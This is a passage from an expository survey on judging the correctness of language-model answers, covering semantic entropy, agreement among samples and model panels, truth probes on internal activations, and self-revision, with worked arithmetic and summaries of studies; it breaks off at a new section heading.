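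Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Free text needs another step, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. In its simplest version, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the output is

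H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing. If eight of ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30.

Other methods use a panel of models. In a panel of *judges*, each model reads a question with two proposed answers and votes for the better one. The output is the majority's choice and its share of the votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) studies a panel in which each model instead solves the problem itself, without seeing the others' work. The output is the most common solution and the share of models that reached it.

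### Why agreeing witnesses are convincing

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 70% of the time. If one witness affirms the claim, the odds that it is true are 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, each additional independent witness who affirms it multiplies the odds by 7/3. With three such witnesses, the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 92.7%.

Now suppose one time in five, all the witnesses repeat what one person told them. That person is also right 70% of the time. The chance that ten witnesses all affirm a true claim is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.163, and the chance that they all affirm a false one is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.060. The odds are therefore only 2.7 to 1.

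| Witnesses who all affirm the claim | Probability it is true if they are always independent | Probability if they repeat one person one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 73.0% |

In the last column, agreement among ten witnesses is less convincing than agreement among three. Ten independent witnesses of this quality would seldom all agree, so when they do, they are probably repeating the same source. As the number of witnesses grows, the probability falls back towards 70%, the same as for a single witness.

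In this example, the correlation between any two witnesses' errors is 0.2. The same correlation can weaken the evidence from agreement much less if it arises because some questions are harder for everyone. Under Liu's formula for varying difficulty, ten agreeing witnesses with a correlation of 0.2 still make the claim about 96% likely. So we need to know why errors are correlated as well as how much.

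### Whether coherence can create credibility

Philosophers have used the example of agreeing witnesses to ask whether a person's beliefs can justify one another just by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of this debate to C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that agreement can make a story highly probable even when each witness is fairly unreliable. He reasoned that a false witness's story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices".

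For example, suppose three independent witnesses answer a question that has one right answer and 100 wrong ones. Each witness is right only 10% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The probability that all three give the right answer is 0.1³ = 0.001, and the probability that all three give the same wrong answer is 0.9³/100² ≈ 0.000073. So if the three agree, their answer is right about 93% of the time, although each of them is usually wrong.

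Lewis thought that each witness must still have some credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if no witness had any credibility alone. The calculation supports Lewis. A witness without credibility is just as likely to affirm a claim when it is false as when it is true, so testimony from one such witness, or from ten, leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson each proved a version of this result. Huemer later objected to the proof's definitions of independence and credibility, and showed that BonJour's position is at least consistent under different ones. That doesn't show that agreement creates credibility, and BonJour gradually moved away from his view.

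Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that coherentists can accept that beliefs need individual credibility, so the result is less damaging to coherentism than it might seem. But coherence is a limited guide to truth even when sources are independent and credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and later Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true.

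Coherence without independent sources is even weaker evidence of truth. Olsson (2002) observes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. The novel's sentences fit together because one author made them fit, and a language model's answers in a conversation can fit together for a similar reason.

Olsson and Shogenji point out in *Can we trust our memories?* (2004) that Lewis's more optimistic claim also depends on the assumption that the possible false stories are equally likely. This assumption often fails for language models, because they are much more likely to give some wrong answers than others.

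### How widely wrong answers are spread

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, replace this assumption with a quantity that researchers can measure. For a given question, let c be the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and β the probability that it gives its most common wrong answer. Then define

L = (1 − c)/β.

L is the total probability of all wrong answers divided by the probability of the most likely wrong answer. If the model always makes the same mistake, L is 1. If it divides its mistakes equally among three wrong answers, L is 3.

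If the model's most likely answer is wrong, its probability is β, which equals (1 − c)/L and so can't be more than 1/L. A most likely answer with a probability above 1/L must therefore be correct. When L is 2, agreement above one half is enough to show that the answer is correct. When L is 1, agreement would have to exceed 100%, so even a unanimous answer could be wrong.

Yes-or-no questions always have an L of 1, because there is only one wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on the same 172. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about whether *Varghese* was real was also yes-or-no. If he had instead asked for a precedent in several fresh conversations, the invented names might well have differed, as the invented titles of Kalai's dissertation did.

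We can't use the condition directly on a new question, because calculating L requires knowing which answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring L on questions with an answer key and then applying the threshold elsewhere. In their tests on questions about charts, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 on items where the leading answer was wrong, which corresponds to a threshold of 67% to 75% agreement. But L was exactly 1 on 27% to 31% of these items, so no threshold could rule out errors across the whole set. L could also differ on other subjects.

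Small samples also tend to make agreement look stronger than it is, because the leading answer in a sample is partly a matter of luck. If a model's four possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the most common answer's share will average 0.54 in a sample of eight and 0.67 in a sample of two.

### Redrawing the same chart

Khanbayov and Kurban chose charts because a program can draw the same data in many styles and calculate the exact answer from it. The correct answer doesn't depend on the colours or the legend, so a model whose answer changes with them has made an error. They made three sets of 350 items, drew each item eight ways, and tested three open models that answer questions about images. For comparison, they sampled eight answers to a single drawing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

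| Model | One answer | Vote over eight samples of one drawing | Vote over eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3 | 57.6 | 62.4 |

Redrawing the chart improved every model by about six points, whereas asking about the same drawing again hardly helped. Agreement across drawings was also a useful sign of correctness. Depending on the model, 86% to 92% of the answers with the highest agreement were right.

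Most of the benefit depended on variation between the drawings. The choice between two plotting libraries (the software that draws the charts) affected the answers more than twice as much as any other style feature. In an earlier run, a space in a folder's name stopped one library from working, so the program drew every chart with the other. In that run, agreement appeared to be a worse guide to correctness than the probabilities the models gave to their own tokens. After the researchers fixed the fault, agreement was the better guide for two models and about equal for the third.

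Khanbayov and Kurban also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, with no information about which were correct. They did this five times, training on five types of chart and keeping two others for testing. Majority-vote accuracy fell in all five runs, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the training types and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the other two. Single-answer accuracy also fell in every run on the other two types. On the training types, it fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in two.

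Their explanation is that this training makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right, which concentrates its errors on fewer wrong answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed: agreement became a worse guide to correctness on the chart types used in training but a slightly better one on the types kept for testing. Measuring L before and after training would be a more direct test. The experiment covered only one model and one training recipe, and other researchers have reported gains from similar training on ordinary photographs. Even so, the falls in all five runs are a good reason not to assume that a more consistent model is more accurate.

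### One model sampled often, or several models

Ding's results show that agreement among one model's answers can be weak evidence of correctness on hard questions. In the study, 53 students drew 265,000 samples from three models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family, using questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher agreement was associated with more correct answers in all twelve comparisons, but never strongly. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's samples also agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate.

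*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of a wrong majority. The model may have a stable preference for one wrong answer, or its samples may depend on one another in some further way. If the cause is a stable preference, drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely.

Separately trained models are less likely to share a preference. Liu took one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel's vote was right on 21, while a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B was right on 13. Some of this gap could come from the other models being stronger. But with average accuracy held equal, panels of different models still outperformed repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points. This advantage almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

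On GPQA, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 questions. Liu inspected the six and attributed none to an error in the answer key. In two, however, the marking program rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". A third is a doubtful error, because the models gave an energy as 1900 kJ/mol while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ/g. The remaining three look like shared mistakes. In one, all four models calculated that a particle makes 2500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the key has 3536.

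Unanimous answers on GPQA were less reliable than six errors in 198 questions suggests, because the panel was seldom unanimous. Liu reports that 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right, which implies that there were only 26 of them. Correcting the two marking failures raises the number of right answers from 20 to 22, or 85% of the 26.

Unanimity was more reliable in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten options per question, where the panel was unanimously wrong on 14.3% of questions. The rate was 0.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 1.4% on a test of school arithmetic and 4.0% on olympiad problems. Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 problems, but this conflicts with the study's own results, since 0.4% of the set of 500 is two problems. When the panel was unanimous on that set, it was right 99.5% of the time. A calculation can go wrong in many ways,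 so models that make separate mistakes will usually get different numbers.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge choosing between two answers has only one way to be wrong, so the value of agreement depends on how independent the judges' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with pairs of answers for which they already had a trusted verdict. They summarise a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, by the number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information:

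n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Researchers made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The 3.5 figure describes the loss of information but doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, with an average error correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested three of Google's Gemini models. Across all six models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini judges. Choosing judges from different companies therefore added almost no independence, though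 Google was the only company with more than one judge in the test.

Some of this correlation may come from faulty verdicts in the test data. If the trusted verdict on a pair is wrong, good judges will be marked wrong together, much as Liu's panel was when the marking program missed a correct answer. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges make few real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the verdicts barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but they acknowledge that systematic faults could still distort the result.

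Adding five small open models to the six stronger ones made the panel more independent, raising its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so independence doesn't make up for every loss of accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

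### Evidence or shared habit

Models can also agree because they have read the same document. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, put 169 radiology questions to 34 models, first without help and then with an identical report compiled from reference material. The median entropy of the answers fell from 0.48 to 0.13, which is the value when 33 of the 34 models agree. The report also raised the average share of models that answered correctly from 74% to 81%. Agreement grew around a right answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. When every model has read the same report, their agreement partly reflects what the report says, so its value as evidence of the right answer depends on whether the report is right.

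Answers taken from a single line of reasoning are even less independent. To save computing time, some systems interrupt a model as it works, ask for its current answer, and stop once several answers in a row agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The first answer repeated in this way was right only 27.5% of the time, whereas the models were right 85.2% of the time when allowed to finish. On one problem, a model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

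Agreement between answers is good evidence that they are correct when each source is somewhat reliable, the sources tend to make different mistakes, and there are many wrong answers they could have given. Four separately trained models that get the same long number for a competition problem come close to meeting these conditions. If the same models all say that a court citation is genuine, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because they had only one way to be wrong and may all have been misled by the same plausible name.

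## Looking for truth in a model's internal activations

If several models all confirm an invented citation, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake. But researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these numbers differ between true and false statements, they might reveal an error that the answers don't.

### How a probe works

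As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for each token. The numbers in these vectors are the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from them. To train one, researchers feed the model statements that they have already labelled true or false, and record the activations, usually at each statement's last token. If h is the recorded vector, the probe's score is

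σ(w·h + b),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on statements it has not seen.

Researchers usually report a probe's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank falsehoods above truths. AUROC measures only the ranking, so anyone using the probe still needs labelled examples to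 decide what score is high enough to trust.

### Reading an Othello board

Before looking for truth, we can ask whether a network trained only on sequences represents what they describe. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million randomly generated games. They represented each square as an arbitrary token and gave the network no information about the rules or the board's layout. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

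The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks, and linear probes like the one above did much worse. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's perspective, instead of as black or white.

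A network could contain this information without using it. To test whether this one used it, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

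So training on form alone can produce internal states that track an Othello board and affect what the network does. But Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas the words of a citation do not determine whether a court decided the case.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict very well without an accurate model of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

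They therefore used a stricter test, which requires a model to allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same situation. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave a legal next turn nearly every time, and a probe could read the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. But the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the best network scored 0.5 and the other two 0.1 or less. The map that the researchers drew from the best network's directions contained physically impossible streets.

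This mattered when they introduced detours. For a network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. A network trained on random journeys handled the same detours almost perfectly. Similarly, Othello-GPT did well on these tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games, perhaps because expert play covers fewer situations.

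In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, it should have applied that law after further training on examples of forces. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. None of the formulas was Newton's, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance at all. The researchers also gave Othello networks further training to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this pattern to the training objective, which directly favours features that affect the next move.

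Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design caused part of the failure with planets. The earlier network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. The researchers used ordinary numerical coordinates, added noise during training, and let their network see only the two most recent positions. A linear probe could then read the gravitational force almost perfectly. When the network could see 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse better than the force, and its predictions were more accurate. So a network's design affects which account of the world it learns, and the most accurate predictions need not come from the account that explains most. The researchers also point out that they had to know which quantities to look for before they could train a probe.

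Chess networks also show that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use in its predictions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tested them against programs that chose legal moves to try to provoke an illegal reply. Every network eventually made illegal moves. Against the networks trained on random games, the most effective program succeeded at least 97% of the time. In most of the 24 networks, the board that a probe read from the activations had no causal role in predicting the next move, unlike in Othello-GPT.

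### Searching for truth without labels

A program can calculate the correct Othello board and so supply the labels, but labels for truth have to come from people, who may not know the answers to the most important questions. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a truth signal without labels.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", so that exactly one is true. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's scores for the two. Training minimises the average over all questions of

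(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word the statement contained. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' direct answers.

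This loss only requires a statement and its negation to receive opposite values, so a probe that gives every falsehood 1 and every truth 0 satisfies it perfectly. So do many probes that have nothing to do with truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe can give 1 to the "yes" statement for every banana question and to the "no" statement for every shed question, and 0 to the other statements. When the researchers added such words at random, the search often found this distinction instead of the one between true and false statements.

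Negation is a relation among statements, and truth is only one of many properties that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. Being widely believed comes close to being another, because people seldom believe both a statement and its negation. Putnam's shifted interpretations raised the same difficulty about reference.

### Probes trained on labelled answers

*Supervised* probes, which learn from labelled examples, avoid this ambiguity, at least on questions like those in their training data. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *The Confidence Manifold* on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives AUROC for four of the eleven models they tested. The second column uses the probability the model assigns to an answer being true, and the third uses semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among sampled answers.

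| Model | Model's own probability | Semantic entropy | Contrast-consistent search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The supervised probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, while methods based on the models' outputs scored between 0.44 and 0.64. The gap closed on three sets of ordinary questions, where Qwen2-7B's own probabilities scored 0.93 to 0.95 and a method based on its activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues explain that a model often states a popular misconception confidently, so its output shows no sign of doubt. Activations therefore seem to help most when a model is confidently wrong.

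The signal is simple enough that comparing averages worked about as well as a trained probe. The researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions chosen with the help of labels, averaged them separately for correct and incorrect answers, and classified each new answer by which average was closer. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the score achieved with the full set. The signal also has some influence on what a model does. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction changed its error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, whereas random directions changed it by less than one point.

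A probe that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average across three other sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, which shows that the activations did contain a strong signal, but its direction was almost unrelated to that of the TruthfulQA probes. Training on several sets together raised the scores on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models. The researchers could find and correct these failures because they had labels for the new questions.

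Cho and colleagues gave the models answers that were already written, which makes the task easier to control but less like ordinary use. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on their own answers. A classifier using activations at the first token of an answer predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer would be correct. That accuracy is less impressive when most answers are correct. On a set of trivia questions, always predicting that Llama 3 8B was right would have been 70% accurate. Predictions from the best internal features were 78% accurate, but asking the model how confident it was did just as well.

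### Correctness or the model's own verdict

A model's judgement of its own answer usually agrees with whether the answer is correct, so a probe that appears to track correctness may instead track the model's judgement. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by looking at cases where they conflict. Four models answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors several times each. Lu then asked each model whether its answers were correct, and kept only the confident verdicts. The conflicting cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 14 × 14 = 197. ChatGPT likewise endorsed its wrong answer about *Varghese*.

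Lu calculated a standard truth direction, the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, in one subject and applied it to conflict cases in the other. The direction tended to rank wrong answers that a model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. This happened for all four models, whichever subject the direction came from, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87 for that ranking.

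Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's verdict. In the new subject, the verdict direction predicted verdicts with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.93, and the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.17 and 0.44. In these cases the correct answers are exactly the ones the model rejected, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that the correctness direction also tended to follow the verdict.

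*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small study of one model and 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical. Probes predicted the model's eventual verdict more accurately (92%) than they predicted the correct classification (79%), with both classes weighted equally. The 92% figure is uncertain because only 12 of the model's verdicts were "coherent".

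Lu deliberately selected conflicts, so the results don't show how common they are. A probe that follows the model's verdict can still be right about most answers, but it will fail on confident errors, where readers most need help. This failure seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' success on misconceptions. One possible explanation is that they trained their probes on hundreds of labelled misconceptions and tested them on more of the same kind, so the probes could use whatever distinguishes a myth from its correction. Lu's cases test whether a direction still tracks correctness after the subject changes.

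### True, false or neither

Most truth probes also assume that every statement is either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that this is wrong for statements a model has learned nothing about. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them *neither*. Ordinary probes often confidently classified these as true or false.

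Their own method trains separate probes for *true*, *false* and *neither*, then combines the results. It uses every token in a statement, not just the last, and can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear. Across 16 models and three subjects, it outperformed the two-way probes and transferred better to new subjects. The directions for *true* and *false* were also not exact opposites, as they would be on a single scale from true to false. This is another problem for contrast-consistent search, whose loss cannot represent a model that has no information about either a statement or its negation.

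A label of *neither* describes what information the model has, not whether the claim is true. The claim about *Varghese* was false, but this label could still have been a useful warning. However, the invented cities have strange names, and a probe might react to how unusual they are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that they need more natural examples to confirm that their labels capture a lack of information. A fictional lawsuit between a plausible plaintiff and a real airline would be a harder test.

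### What the labels are for

These findings rule out the strong thesis that nothing inside a symbol-manipulating system tracks the world. Othello-GPT's activations track the state of the board, and a language model's activations often differ between correct and incorrect answers, sometimes even when its output shows no sign of a problem.

The weaker verification claim still holds, because someone has to find out what an internal signal means. A signal may track truth reliably, but it takes labelled examples to find out which end of it means "true". After that, a trained probe needs only the model's activations, though labelled examples will be needed again if the signal later becomes unreliable. In these experiments, labelled examples both identified the signal and showed when it had stopped working. This fits the theorem that labelled falsehoods make it possible to detect hallucinations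 where true statements alone do not.

There is a good argument that labels will become less important. Information about what is true helps a model predict text on every subject, whereas a distinction like the one between "banana" and "shed" helps with very few. A search could therefore require a signal to be consistent with entailment as well as negation, to stay the same when a statement is rephrased, and to work across many subjects. Most signals other than truth would fail these tests. Cho and colleagues' results offer some support, since contrast-consistent search was close to chance on GPT-2 but scored 0.80 and 0.85 on the two models with seven billion parameters. However, they tested only four models, and the larger ones had also been trained to follow instructions, so we can't tell whether size made the difference.

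One rival to truth, the model's own verdict, would probably pass all these tests. A capable model's verdicts are likely to mostly respect negation and entailment, and Lu found that the verdict signal carries over to new subjects. To distinguish this signal from truth, researchers need cases where someone has found that the model's verdict is wrong. If a few dozen labels are enough to find a signal, a few dozen well-chosen cases might be enough to tell the two apart, but people would still have to check them against something other than the model.

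## Models that correct and train themselves

Developers often rely on a model's judgments of its own answers without first testing whether those judgments are accurate. They may have the model review and revise an answer before anyone reads it, or train the model on rewards calculated from its own outputs. A bad reward can do more damage than a bad revision because it changes the model's weights, which can make every later answer worse instead of just one.

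### When checking is easier than answering

One way to factor 8,051 by hand is to divide it by each prime in turn until one divides it evenly, which happens at 83, the twenty-third prime. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication, so a model that multiplies well could reject its own wrong factorisations without outside help. It could not check a guess at a stranger's birthday this way, because no calculation can test the date.

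Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference with the *generation-verification gap*. A model answers each question many times, scores its own answers, and discards those with low scores. The gap is then

accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

If 40% of all answers are right and 55% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, but its gap was 17 points, so its kept answers were right nearly three times as often as its answers overall. Smaller Qwen-2 models had a gap of about zero on the same puzzles, which shows that a problem can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly.

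*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the result about facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When given a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. The two results may differ because Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own mistakes, which they probably found plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores.

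More reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or recognition in these tests. Recognition can also fail after a model learns a changed fact. Davidson and colleagues taught smaller models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked, but they often accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### Asking a model to think again

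In early experiments, models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying (Huang, Chen and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no case on general tasks in which models successfully corrected their mistakes using only feedback from a prompted model. Correction did work with reliable external feedback or large-scale further training.

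Some of the gains that other researchers had reported came from using an answer key. If a program prompts for a revision only when the first answer is wrong, revision can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the program needs the key to identify the wrong answers.

Newer experiments show that the negative verdict is too strong as a general claim, although *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still presents it as current. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers without tools or feedback. One task was SAT, in which a model must make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. For example, making A and C true satisfies "(A or B) and (not-A or C)", which anyone can confirm by checking each clause. Another task was a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions from the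 test Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
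| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for expert questions) | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

Every model improved substantially on SAT except Gemini Pro, which had little room to improve. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems. On the expert questions, Gemini Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain too small to be statistically significant. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same computing time to generate more samples, so some of the improvement may come simply from having another try.

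In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models, some of them trained to reason at length. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the yes-or-no questions, Zhang also tried five ways of asking 11 of the models to reconsider. All five lowered accuracy on average, but the wording mattered, and the more forceful requests mainly led models to abandon right answers.

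Whether revision pays also depends on how good the first answers are. Let *a* be the model's initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers it repairs, and *h* the share of right answers it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

A model that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones would gain 13 points if it started at 60% accuracy. It would lose almost three if it started at 95%, because it would have few mistakes to repair and many right answers to spoil. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also started with high accuracy on school arithmetic, with 1,220 of 1,319 answers right, then repaired 27 and spoiled 31. A length limit also cut off about half of its initial reasoning. Another reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, started at about 80% and gained 6.5 points.

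Reasoning models also do much of their revising before their first answer, as the experiment on stopping them early showed, so a separate review has less to fix. Neither Stav and colleagues nor Zhang tested the strongest models of late 2026, but any model that already gets nearly everything right has to review very carefully to improve its answers.

Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to request a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier decided. Elsewhere a classifier blocked useful revisions, and Zhang regards these results as exploratory. The classifiers also had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong.

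### Missing premises and usable ones

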